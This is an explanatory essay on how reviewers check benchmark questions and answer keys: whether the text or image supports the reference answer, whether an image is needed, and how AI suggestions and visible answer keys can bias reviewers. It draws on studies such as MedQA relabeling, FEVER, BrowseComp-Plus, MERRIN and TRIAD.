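In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a task with correct answers, using ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure attributed to "the AI" and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong row or year. They caught only 31% of the errors that they couldn't recognize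 without applying the definitions in the instructions.

A chance of a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no real difference, and it didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the correct value after rejecting one, which is a reason not to make approving the only easy option on a review form. People who were skeptical of AI did better than people who liked it.

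The suggestions don't fully explain the 31%. Everyone in the experiment saw one, so there is no way to tell how many of the same errors people would have made on their own. In one table the suggested figure was right, but seeing why took some knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% of people handled it correctly. The rest rejected the correct suggestion, so some of the errors must have come from the difficulty of the rules rather than from deference to the suggestions.

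Whatever the cause, an approval is weak evidence when reviewers catch so few errors. In the benchmark where 90% of the answers are right, suppose a reviewer never rejects a right answer but catches only 31% of wrong ones. Her approval raises confidence in an answer from 90% to 92.9%, compared with 98.6% for a blind match. If she catches 82% of wrong answers, her approval raises it to 98.0%. Informed review can therefore work well for slips that are visible on the page but badly for errors of principle.

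Older studies give mixed evidence on whether seeing a suggested answer biases annotators. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), people who corrected a program's analysis of sentences produced worse annotations than people who started from scratch and then went through a review. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that suggestions raised agreement between annotators by about 0.1, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and took this as a sign of bias. In one of its two domains, the effect lasted after the suggestions stopped. But the non-expert annotators in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* corrected the model 99 times when it had labelled an irrelevant post as a comment.

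Warning reviewers that a model is often wrong may help some of them. In another part of their project, Recchia and colleagues had clinicians answer hard medical questions while looking at a long answer from GPT-4, which was usually wrong according to the key. Partway through, they told the clinicians how badly the model did. One clinician then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the key 58% of the time, up from 46%. The other clinicians' rates of agreement didn't change. The warning came with a later batch of questions rather than being randomly assigned, so the batch itself might explain some of the difference.

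### The relabeling of MedQA

A reviewer can get some of the benefits of both methods by answering first and then looking at the key. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google's paper on its Med-Gemini models, used this design to recheck the 1,273 test questions of MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen American primary care physicians took part, and at least three reviewed each question. Each physician first chose one or more options and noted whether the question referred to missing material, such as a figure or a lab result. The physician then saw the key and could keep or change the answer. The researchers counted a vote that the key was wrong only if the physician's final answer still left out the key's answer.

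Two physicians' answers overlapped by about 50% on average before they saw the key and about 75% afterwards. Some of this increase could be deference to the key, and some could be learning, since physicians who have forgotten a rare syndrome may recognize it when they see it in the key. The two explanations cannot be separated because no group reconsidered its answers without seeing the key.

When the researchers required a unanimous vote from three physicians, they estimated that 2.9% of the questions had a wrong key, 3.8% lacked necessary information and 0.7% had more than one correct answer. With a majority vote, they would have discarded up to 20.9% of the questions. The unanimous vote is likely to miss some faults, because a question with a wrong key is kept if even one physician comes to accept that key. The majority vote probably rejects many sound questions that two physicians got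 wrong, as they spent only a little over four minutes per question on average. Missing information, at least, is easy to confirm. In *Medmarks* (2026), physicians reviewing a sample of MedQA still found questions that mention a photograph or heart tracing that isn't included.

An AI auditor can follow the same order. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a Claude model picked its own answer to each medical question before it rated the answer key. A second reviewer then had to defend the key against every complaint, and 125 of the 136 complaints survived. This second step is useful in human adjudication too, because it makes someone look for a reading on which the question's author was right.

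### Questions at the edge of expertise

All of these methods depend on somebody being able to tell who is right, which may not be possible on the hardest questions. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could look things up online, but on 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians gave the reference answer. Recchia and colleagues could not say whether the reference answer was wrong, the question was too hard, or doctors trained in Britain follow different practices from the ones an American exam assumes. The model's misleading answers may also have steered the clinicians away from the reference answers. And because GPT-4's answer had differed from the reference answer on 80% of the questions, the set may have contained an unusual number of wrong reference answers.

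Such cases stay unresolved because developers don't know how often experts answer very hard questions correctly or what share of the keys to those questions are right. An expert might reach the right answer only half the time, rather than the 80% assumed earlier. If 90% of the keys are right, a key that two such experts fail to match still has a 74% chance of being right. But authors also make more mistakes on very hard questions, and if only 70% of the keys are right, the chance falls to 42%.

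When a reviewer and a question's author disagree, the developers can still narrow down the cause. If the reviewer writes out their reasoning, an adjudicator can look for the step where it differs from the author's, which is often easier to judge than the whole problem. If the reviewer seems to have been tired or rushed, the developers can include the question in a later batch and see whether the reviewer's answer changes. A specialist in the exact subfield may settle a question that two generalists could not, but if no specialist is available, there may be nobody else to ask. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used statistics to identify suspicious questions across many benchmarks, but it counted every GPQA reference answer as correct because people outside the field could not reliably judge them.

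## How do reviewers check that the text supports the answer?

An item can have a true reference answer that its text doesn't establish, like the LegalBench item with the missing tax rates. Suppose an item asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out, and cites a page that gives the release date, November 1968, but not his date of birth. The reference answer, 25, is true, but the cited page doesn't give enough information to work it out. This doesn't matter in a trivia quiz, but it does if the benchmark tests whether a model can answer from a given document or cite evidence for its answers.

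To check textual support, reviewers have to judge whether the text is enough to establish the answer, not whether the answer is true.

### Degrees of support

The table shows how four invented texts would support the answer that Harrison was 25.

| Degree of support | Text |
|---|---|
| Mentions the answer | "The shop sold 25 copies of *Wonderwall Music*." |
| Partly supports it | "*Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968." |
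| Establishes it only with another passage | The release date on one page and his date of birth, 25 February 1943, on another |
| Establishes it alone | A page that gives both dates, or states his age |

A program that searches for the string "25" would accept the first text, which is irrelevant, and reject a page that gives his age as "twenty-five".

TREC, NIST's series of search technology evaluations, uses a simpler scale. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a judge compares one sentence with one cited passage and chooses "full support", "partial support" or "no support". The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) keeps these grades and weights them 1, 0.5 and 0. Because the judge grades each passage separately, two pages that together establish Harrison's age would each get "partial support". To approve a benchmark item, a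 reviewer also has to judge the passages together.

### FEVER and "not enough info"

*FEVER* (Thorne et al., 2018) includes evidence in its answer key. The dataset contains 185,445 short claims. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for example by negating a claim or swapping a name. In a separate step, annotators who didn't know the original sentence checked each claim against the introductions of Wikipedia pages and labeled it "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also had to select the sentences that justified their decision. The third label means that Wikipedia doesn't have enough information to support or refute the claim, so it can be the right label for a true claim.

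Thorne and colleagues told annotators to imagine that they had only the selected sentences. For example, the claim "Shakira is Canadian" should be labeled "not enough info" unless a sentence explicitly rules out Canadian citizenship. Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, which most people would treat as a refutation, but a person can hold two citizenships.

The team rechecked 227 claims and found that annotators had handled 91.2% correctly. Only four had the wrong label. More often, the label was right but the selected sentences weren't enough to justify it, an error that comparing labels alone would have missed. The team's best program chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but only 31.87% when it also had to return the right evidence.

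Annotators also missed a lot of valid evidence. For 1% of the claims, expert annotators with no suggested time limit searched all of Wikipedia for every relevant sentence. The ordinary annotators had found 72.36% of this evidence. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert added 34 sentences, mostly from lists of his films. One sufficient set of sentences is all a reviewer needs to show that an answer has support. But if a benchmark also grades the evidence a model cites, the model can lose credit for a good sentence that no annotator recorded. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a competition based on the dataset, whose organizers dealt with this by reviewing new evidence that the competing programs found and using it to extend the test set.

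### Understanding the statement before seeing the source

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed a more general test, Attributable to Identified Sources, in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). They designed it for model-written text, but it works equally well for reference answers. A statement passes if a reader would agree that it is true "according to" the source. By design, the test does not check whether the source is right.

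Annotators apply the test in two stages. They first see the statement, along with any earlier turns of the conversation it belongs to, and decide whether they can understand everything in it. The screen shows the source only if they can, and they then check the statement against it and fail the statement if any detail is unsupported.

Reviewers should judge whether the text is clear before they see the source, just as they should before they see the answer, because either can make unclear wording look clear. Suppose a summary reads "He resigned after the vote." A reader with the article open knows who "he" is and which vote is meant, and may not notice that the summary leaves both out. Rashkin and colleagues point out that people are used to cooperating in conversation and tend to forgive such gaps. They found it crucial to hide the source during the first stage, though they give no figures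 for what happens when it is visible. Reviewers of benchmark questions can make the same mistake, since a question about "the study" looks clear to someone who has the study open.

The annotators were less strict than experts even with the source hidden. On 50 news summaries, their agreement with two of the paper's authors was no better than chance on which summaries were understandable, but much higher on which ones the article supported.

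Rashkin and colleagues also applied the test to reference texts written by people. In a sample from a news summarization dataset, the source article fully supported only 54.1% of the understandable reference summaries. The figure was 15.6% in a dataset of conversations about Wikipedia topics and about 90% in the other two datasets. The news summaries came from journalists' own highlights and the conversation replies from people chatting, so the writers had little reason to stick to the source. If a benchmark uses such texts as its answer key, a model that sticks to the source can lose points for leaving out details it was never given.

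### BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions that require extensive web searches. A typical question describes a person or thing through several obscure clues. OpenAI released the answers without the pages that support them. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus* so that every system would search the same fixed collection of documents. To do this, they had to find and check evidence for each answer.

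The team started by giving OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer. The model had to break the question into clues and list a web page and a passage for each one. The team dropped 124 questions because the model produced no usable evidence for them, and another 137 because it couldn't download all the pages, some of which didn't exist. That left 1,005 questions for 14 university students to review.

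Reviewers first marked the words in the documents that justified each clue. They then decided whether the clues and evidence together would let a person answer the whole question. If the question described someone by five characteristics, the documents had to confirm all five. When the evidence fell short, reviewers had to revise the clues and search the web for at least 20 minutes before giving up.

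830 questions passed. Most of the others failed because the reviewers couldn't find enough evidence. The team also removed 42 questions that depended on distances in Google Maps, and 13 with ambiguous or multiple answers. One of the 13 asked for the username of a story's author when the story credited three usernames.

Requiring reviewers to mark the passage that supports the answer makes careless approval harder. If they only have to click "supported", they can approve a page just because it is about the right person. Having to mark a passage makes them notice when there is nothing to mark, and a second reviewer can check the marked passage in seconds. In the emissions-table experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one took extra typing. Marking adds work to approval instead. Chen and colleagues say that marking encourages high-quality verification,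 but they didn't compare it with a simple yes-or-no form.

Marked passages can't replace the second judgment, though. One BrowseComp question asks for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor are different people with the same name. A reviewer could still mark a passage naming the book's author on one page and a passage describing the actor's return on another, so each clue would seem to have support even though the question is faulty.

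The review took more than 400 hours, or about 24 minutes for each of the 1,005 questions and 29 minutes for each one that passed. Questions in the finished benchmark have an average of 6.1 evidence documents, so reviewers averaged less than five minutes per document. Documents in the collection average 5,179 words, which most people would need about 20 minutes to read. Unless the evidence documents are unusually short, the reviewers must have looked for relevant passages instead of reading whole documents, and could have missed a sentence elsewhere that contradicted the one they marked.

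When the team had reviewers check samples of each other's work, the reviewers agreed more than 80% of the time on average. If this figure refers to the decision to pass or reject a question, much of the agreement could be due to chance, because two reviewers who each passed 83% of questions at random would agree 71% of the time.

A separate test gives better evidence that the documents are sufficient. GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions correctly when it received all the evidence documents, and people confirmed that the documents contained enough to answer the rest. The same model answered 14.58% correctly when it had to find documents with a basic keyword search, so it can't have known most of the answers already. Still, a model can sometimes pick the right name out of a document without confirming every clue.

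*FineVerify* (2026) later identified 10 faulty questions in a subset of 200, counting a question only when two reviewers agreed. Some had an inconsistency in the question, answer or evidence, and others had more than one valid answer. The BrowseComp-Plus procedure is poorly suited to finding questions with more than one valid answer. o3 and the students started from the reference answer and looked for evidence that supported it, so they had no reason to look for a different answer that fit the clues equally well.

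Later users can't easily recheck the students' decisions. According to *From Crawled to Published* (2025), the released benchmark identifies the evidence documents but not the marked passages, so the paper's project had to reconstruct the passages with a program and a language model. Other developers have adopted the same two judgments. In BrowseCore, a benchmark described in *RIVO* (2026), reviewers check each clue and then the evidence as a whole. A question can go through up to five rounds of searching before they remove it.

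### Relabeling fact-verification benchmarks

Like FEVER, many newer benchmarks pair a statement with a label for whether a text supports it. They test "fact verifiers", models that check whether other models' statements have support. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels in examples from 14 such benchmarks.

The team first had a model read each statement without its document, much like the first stage of Rashkin and colleagues' test. This step removed about 42% of the examples, including "Employees have 52 days to accept", which doesn't identify the employees or the offer. The team also removed statements copied almost word for word from the document. After balancing the labels and deleting duplicates, they had 1,749 examples left.

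Four large models then judged each statement and generated explanations for their verdicts. For 40% of the examples, at least one model's verdict differed from the original label. Another model rated whether each explanation covered the whole statement, fit the verdict and used sound steps. Only the 344 examples (19.7%) with an explanation that passed all three ratings went to human reviewers.

Five of the paper's authors inspected the examples, with two people on each. They judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether any point in it was debatable. When both found nothing debatable, they counted the original label as wrong if they both judged the reasoning correct, and counted the example as the model's error if they both judged it incorrect. The two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the examples in the first round. They took a second look at many of the disagreements to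 catch slips, then treated the remaining examples as ambiguous.

Seo and colleagues found that 117 of the 1,749 examples (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The other 68 flagged examples were model errors. The review probably missed some wrong labels and ambiguous examples, because nobody inspected the 1,405 examples that the models hadn't flagged. It could also have overcounted them, because the annotators read a plausible argument against each label before judging it, and such arguments can sway people. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined 16% to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered the examples and balanced the labels.

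After the team corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, all nine ranked models scored higher, some by much more than others. The table shows the five models that scored highest before the correction. The scores are macro F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported statements.

| Model | Score and rank before | Score and rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
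| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

MiniCheck is a small model trained for fact verification, and the other four are general-purpose models. On the ambiguous examples, graded by their original labels, MiniCheck scored 30.9 and o1 scored 9.4. So MiniCheck's original lead over o1 came at least partly from examples with no clear answer.

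However, the selection method may have favored the general-purpose models. A label could change only if one of the four large models disputed it. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking to avoid bias, but similar models probably dispute many of the same labels. This overlap would also help explain o1's very low score on the ambiguous examples. To find out how much of MiniCheck's fall was due to the selection method, someone would also have to inspect a random sample of the unflagged examples, or those on which MiniCheck disagreed with the label.

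### Support that takes several steps

Some answers can be checked only by combining several pieces of evidence. For example, one FEVER claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Checking it requires two Wikipedia pages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that states that this is the most populous county. Thorne and colleagues found that 16.82% of FEVER claims required a combination of sentences, and that the evidence for 12.15% came from more than one page.

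In *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe Double-Bench, a benchmark that records a separate set of evidence pages for each step in answering a question. This shows which step each page supports, which a single list of pages would not. A system has enough evidence only if it finds at least one page from every set. For example, if a question depends on where riots happened and on the county's population, three pages about the location can't make up for a missing page about the population. A model assigned the pages, and human annotators changed 8% of its labels. The paper reports 92% agreement, but this seems to be the share of labels the annotators left unchanged, not a measure of how often independent reviewers would agree.

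Reviewers are also more likely to make a mistake on long chains. If a reviewer judges each clue correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, she will judge all five clues of a question correctly only 77% of the time.

### Sources that conflict or change

One source can fully support an answer while another contradicts it. The "according to" test won't reveal this, because it checks the answer only against the given source. Reviewers then have to decide which source to trust, and they may not be good at it. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral. Of those that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable, they classified about 70% as trustworthy. When reviewers can't resolve a conflict, the developers can name the source in the question or remove the question,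 as Haas and colleagues did with many of theirs.

Support can also disappear when a page changes. A saved copy protects against this, but it may not contain everything the reviewer saw. *FineVerify* describes an OECD page with data on mammography machines, where the 2023 figures appear only after a click that leaves the web address unchanged. An automatic checker that read the page without clicking could not confirm the correct answer, Finland.

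Moving a benchmark to a different collection of documents raises the same problem on a larger scale. *CORE* (2026) describes a version of BrowseComp-Plus that uses a web collection built independently of the questions. A question qualified only if the new collection supported every step of its reasoning. The released version has 57 questions, compared with 830 in the original. Reviewers have to check support again for each collection, even though the answers are still true.

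### Knowledge the reviewer adds without noticing

Reviewers often fill gaps in the evidence from memory. One FEVER claim is that David Beckham "was with United", and a possible piece of evidence is a sentence about his debut for Manchester United. A soccer fan will accept that sentence immediately, although "United" could refer to many other things on Wikipedia, including an airline. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators accepted a document about someone called only "mayer" as support for a statement about the musician John Mayer, but the experts did not.

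In about a fifth of the ambiguous examples that Seo and colleagues found, the main problem was knowledge missing from the document. For example, one document lists the consonants of the Araona language in phonetic symbols, and the statement to check is that Araona has the Spanish ñ. Readers will find support for the statement only if they know the phonetic symbol for that sound.

Reviewers can't exclude all outside knowledge, because they need some to understand any text. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a text that lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A reader can add these to conclude that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only if they know that these three films make up the trilogy. Their formal definition relies on the judgment of a "generic hearer", but Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators differ in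 culture and expertise.

Under FEVER's guidelines, annotators who weren't certain had to ask what further information they would need, and they could add another Wikipedia page as evidence. Reviewers can similarly write down each missing fact, so that the developers can add a source for it or decide that every reader should know it. This works only if the reviewer notices the gap, so it helps if someone who doesn't know the subject also checks the evidence. That person may reject some sound items because they don't know the field's conventions, but an expert can restore those during adjudication.

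## How do reviewers check that the image supports the answer and is needed?

When an item includes an image, reviewers check whether the image, together with the question and any given text, is enough to establish the reference answer (visual support), and whether a solver could find the answer without the image (visual necessity). An item can pass one check and fail the other. The question about which city the Colosseum is in passes the check for visual support but fails the one for visual necessity, because a solver can answer it without the image. A question about the total on a receipt can't be answered without the photograph of the receipt, but it fails the check for visual support if the photograph is too blurred to read.

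The table sets out the possible cases with invented examples. "Text" means the question and any passage that comes with it.

| What is enough to answer | Example | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | A photograph of the Colosseum and the question "Which city is the Colosseum in?" | Reject the item as a test of vision, or rewrite it so that the image matters ("Which city is this building in?") |
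| The image alone | A sales chart with labeled axes, a passage about the shop's founder, and the question "In which year did the shop sell the most bicycles?" | Keep it as a test of reading charts, but not as a test of combining text and image |
| Only the two together | A sales chart with no unit, a passage explaining that the chart counts hundreds of bicycles, and the question "How many bicycles did the shop sell in 2023?" | Keep it |
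| Neither, even together | The same chart and passage, which both stop at 2023, and the question "How many bicycles did the shop sell in 2025?" | Add the missing information or discard the item, unless "cannot tell" is the intended answer |

If either the text or the image alone is enough to answer the question, the item belongs in the first row, because a solver can ignore the image. A reviewer who has seen the image can't forget it, so the reviewer has to try the question without the image first, or someone else has to make that attempt.

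### Does the image establish the answer?

Yue, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Vision*, describe a four-step checklist for visual support. Their benchmark has 7,496 questions about the text in 1,839 images, such as menus and receipts, in 11 languages used in Southeast Asia. A model generated the questions and answers, and annotators then checked each pair:

1. They decided whether the visible content was enough to answer the question, and removed questions that were trivial or needed outside knowledge.
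2. They made the wording clear and put numbers, units, dates and currencies into a standard form.
3. They checked that the names, numbers and amounts in the question and answer matched the image, and that the answer followed from the visible text alone, if necessary with a simple calculation.
4. They labeled the skills the question requires, such as reading text or comparing values.

Yue and colleagues illustrate the steps with a receipt for 12.80 Singapore dollars. The model's question is "What is the total?" and its answer is 12.0. A first revision asks for the total price on the receipt in dollars, with the answer 12.50. The question is clearer, but the answer is still wrong, and a reviewer thinking only about the wording could easily pass it. The third step catches the error, and the final version asks for the total in Singapore dollars, with the answer 12.80.

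Reviewers can also mark the parts of the image that establish the answer, much as the BrowseComp-Plus reviewers marked passages of text. In *DRAGON* (Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently reviewed each of 2,445 questions about charts, maps, circuit diagrams and other diagrams, along with its answer. They selected the smallest set of regions that justifies the answer. One chart question asks for the difference between favorable and unfavorable opinion in 1985. The evidence is the two data points for that year, 64 and 28, and the answer is 36. On a map, the evidence may be a state and the part of the legend that explains its color. Annotators had to flag items that were ambiguous or that the diagram couldn't answer, and a senior annotator settled disagreements.

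Iyengar and colleagues report agreement on samples of 100 questions from two of the six source datasets. They used a strict criterion, which requires the selected regions to cover every step of the reasoning, and a looser one, which requires only the main evidence. The last column is kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Source of the questions | Criterion | Agreement | Kappa |
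|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | Every step | 87% | 0.658 |
| ChartQA (charts) | Main evidence | 83% | 0.589 |
| Circuit-VQA (circuit diagrams) | Every step | 73% | 0.464 |
| Circuit-VQA (circuit diagrams) | Main evidence | 85% | 0.540 |

For circuits, annotators agreed more often about the main evidence than about the full chain, perhaps because it is hard to decide which wires and connectors belong in the chain. The four-point difference for charts could be due to chance in samples of this size. The figures probably overstate agreement on the whole task, because they cover only choices among regions already on the screen, not regions that annotators drew themselves. The annotators also saw a model's suggestions, which may have pulled them toward the same choice.

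Iyengar and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of regions can be equally valid. One reviewer might confirm the height of a bar from the axis, and another from the number printed above it. A mismatch between their boxes therefore doesn't mean that the diagram fails to support the answer. Marking regions also can't show that an item needs its image, since a reviewer could draw an accurate box around the Colosseum even if the question can be answered without the picture.

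Some images are hard even for specialists to judge. *M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 469,264 claims, each paired with a figure and caption from a scientific paper, and the task is to decide whether they support the claim. Two experts judged each of 200 claims without seeing the benchmark's label. They agreed on 79.6% of the general science claims but only 65.4% of the medical ones, many of which involve scans. When experts saw the labels for another 1,295 claims, they agreed with 79.2% of the general science labels and 84.9% of the medical ones.

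The rise from 65.4% to 84.9% is weak evidence that experts deferred to the label, because the first number measures how often two experts agreed with each other and the second measures how often experts agreed with the label. If two experts each choose the benchmark's label 78% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree with each other about 66% of the time (0.78 × 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.22). The better comparison for the medical claims is therefore about 78% without labels and 85% with them. For general science, the same calculation gives about 88% without labels, higher than the 79% with them. Seeing the label may have swayed the medical experts a little, but the results as a whole don't show a consistent effect.

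### Searching for a way around the image

*MERRIN* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most thorough manual checks of necessity. The benchmark has 162 questions that AI agents answer by searching the web. Each question must require at least one non-text source, such as a photograph, chart or video, but its wording can't point to that source. One question asks in which year Safari overtook Internet Explorer in global market share according to StatCounter, without mentioning that the answer is in a chart. Question writers were instructed to avoid anything that a caption or the surrounding text would reveal.

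Six annotators wrote the questions and four reviewed them, and nobody reviewed their own. The reviewer first derived the answer again from the sources the writer had cited, and checked that the question was clear and made sense on its own. She also tried it on ChatGPT with web browsing, and the team revised or removed questions that ChatGPT consistently answered correctly. She then divided the question into sub-questions and used Google to try to answer each one from text. Next, she searched with the known answer in the query to see whether the text of any page stated or implied it. The instructions encouraged her to be thorough but set a limit of 20 searches. A question passed only if it had at least one sub-question that she could not answer from text with either kind of search.

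Suppose a question is how many people appear on the cover of the first album by the band that recorded a certain song. The reviewer can identify the band and the album from text. She searches for the number of people on the cover and finds nothing useful. But when she adds the answer, "four people", to the query, she finds an old review that describes "the four of them on a pier". The question fails the check because a better search engine, or an agent that searched longer, could have found that review without knowing the answer.

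Knowing the answer makes a reviewer stricter in this search, because she is looking for a reason to reject the question, whereas it makes her more lenient in most of the checks described so far. She still can't prove that no text gives the answer. Twenty searches may miss a page, and someone may later publish a description of the album cover.

Reviewers rejected about 39.5% of the candidates in the first round, for one or more of the reasons above. The writers repaired 45.3% of those, which then passed the second round. This raised the share of original candidates that passed to about 78%, so deleting the first-round failures would have discarded many usable questions.

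Models' scores suggest that the check worked for most questions but not necessarily for all. Six models that had to answer without search averaged 17.3%, and the best got 24.7%. Some of their correct answers will be lucky guesses, since a small number or a recent year isn't hard to guess. Others may come from text that the models saw in training and the reviewers never found. Wang and colleagues also gave four Gemini models with built-in search a tool for watching videos, and their accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, so the videos must have helped on some questions, though the average doesn't show which.

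The answer check may be the weaker part of the protocol. Five undergraduates answered a sample of 50 questions with ordinary web search and got 71.4% right. Of their wrong answers, 43% were small miscounts, such as counting one album cover too many, and another 29% came from reading the wrong detail in the right source. A reviewer who knows the reference answer may recount until she reaches it, so it would be safer to have reviewers solve questions like these without seeing the answer first.

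### Testing every combination

*TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 327 multiple-choice questions, each combining text, an image and a sound recording. Each question must have exactly one possible answer when all three parts are present, and at least two when any part is missing. Reviewers considered all six incomplete versions of each question, three with one part and three with two.

In one example, two colleagues sit at a kitchen table with a pile of burnt toast, and the text is "Sure, that was a really helpful suggestion." The question is how the speaker feels about the suggestion, and the options are grateful, sarcastic, ambivalent and surprised. The words could be sincere or sarcastic, and a neutral face could go with either. Tone of voice can show which is meant, but only to someone who also knows what the people are discussing and can see how they react.

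Five annotators with training in linguistics or language technology shared the work. After checks of the grammar and the recording, three of them went through the incomplete versions of each question together and noted which options were still possible in each version. One of the three then answered the complete question without seeing the reference answer, and the team revised or discarded the question if the two answers differed. About a quarter of the candidate questions failed the check of incomplete versions, and about 40% passed the whole process.

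This blind solver wasn't fully independent, since she had just discussed the item with two colleagues. A separate audit of 50 questions gives better evidence that the answers are sound. Agreement on the correct answer in that audit had a kappa of 0.84.

The evidence on necessity is less reassuring. The table shows the percentage of questions that people and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered correctly with parts of the item missing. (The people answered a sample of 100 questions, and the model answered all of them.)

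| What the solver received | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| No image | 72.5% | 87.1% |
| No audio | 68.3% | 82.9% |
| Text only | 41.8% | 85.7% |
| Only the question and options | 24.3% | 29.1% |

If the text and audio always left at least two equally plausible options, nobody could expect to score above 50% without the image. People scored 72.5% without it, so one of the remaining options must often have been more plausible than the others. The reviewers' rule allows this because it requires only that a second option be *possible*, so a question can pass even when people can make a good guess without the image.

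Gemini's 85.7% with text alone is harder to explain. Kang and colleagues attribute such scores to shortcuts and argue that they don't show the missing parts are unnecessary. But the shortcuts must be somewhere in the items. The questions come in groups that share a scene, and within a group the correct answer changes when the image, the recording or another cue changes. With text alone, Gemini still answered every question correctly in 42.6% of the groups. A model should give the same answer whenever it receives the same text, so the text must differ between questions in roughly that share of groups or more. The team allowed small changes to the questions and options within a group, and some of these may give the answer away. People hardly benefited from them, so reviewers would have had trouble noticing them. Testing a model on the text alone would have exposed the problem before release.

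### Filters that withhold the image

While building a benchmark, many developers have a model try each question without its image and drop the questions it gets right. Two benchmarks from 2024 helped make this method standard. MMStar gave questions from older benchmarks to several language models without the images, dropped those that the models often got right, and had people select 1,500 from the rest. MMMU-Pro applied a similar filter to MMMU, a set of college-level questions, and raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten.

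A newer variant replaces the image with a description. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) wanted 1,200 problems to test whether models actually use the sketches and marks they add to an image while reasoning. One model saw the image and the question and described the relevant details without answering. A second model got only the question and the description and tried to answer five times. The team removed any problem the second model answered correctly at least three times. People then rechecked the remaining problems for ambiguity and for whether they depended on the image.

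This filter also discards questions that need their image. The bicycle question about the North shop needs its chart, but the filter would discard it because a model could answer it from a description that lists the height of every bar. *TRIAD* suggests this would happen often. People in that study scored 95.1% with the image, 90.5% with a written description instead, and 72.5% with neither. The stricter filter suits Yan and colleagues, who wanted problems that are hard to put into words. A developer who only wants to exclude questions like the one about the Colosseum should withhold the image without substituting a description.

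Both kinds of filter make two kinds of mistake. One is removing questions that need the image when the model guesses the answer correctly. The table shows how often this would happen if the model picked options at random.

| Number of options | Chance of passing a single try | Chance of getting at least three of five right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.9% |

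Repeated tries help only if the model's guesses vary. A model that always picks the same option will be right all five times or not at all, so its chance of guessing a four-option question correctly every time is back to 25%. Shuffling the options between tries reduces this problem. Adding more options, as MMMU-Pro does, or asking for a written answer also helps. Yan and colleagues converted all but 127 of their problems to free-form questions, but only after they had run the filter.

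The filter can also make the opposite mistake and keep a question that doesn't need its image because the model happened to fail. If a model can answer a question from the text alone 40% of the time, there is about a 68% chance that it will get fewer than three of five tries right and the question will stay in. A question may also stay in because the filter's model lacks knowledge that would let another model answer without the image.

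*M2-Verify* shows how many claims can pass a filter without needing the figure. The paper discarded a claim if a model could verify it from the figure's caption alone, then tested models on the finished benchmark with and without the figures. The table gives micro-F1 scores, which here amount to the percentage of claims a model labels correctly.

| Model | Medical, no figure | Medical, with figure | General science, no figure | General science, with figure |
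|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.0 | 71.3 | 53.2 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.5 | 77.5 | 46.6 | 65.0 |

Whether the medical claims appear to need their figures depends on which model is tested. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 21 points shows that the figures contain useful information, but Qwen's score without them shows that the captions and claims are often enough for a correct label, whether through real evidence or through patterns in how the claims are written. The order of the steps may be part of the reason. *M2-Verify* seems to have filtered the true claims first and then altered some of them to create false ones, so a caption could contradict an altered claim that never went through the filter.

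Testing several models without the image and relying on the best result reduces this risk, but if every model fails, that shows only that those models couldn't answer. A manual search like the one for *MERRIN* can find facts that no model remembers, and models may notice patterns in the answer options that no person would.

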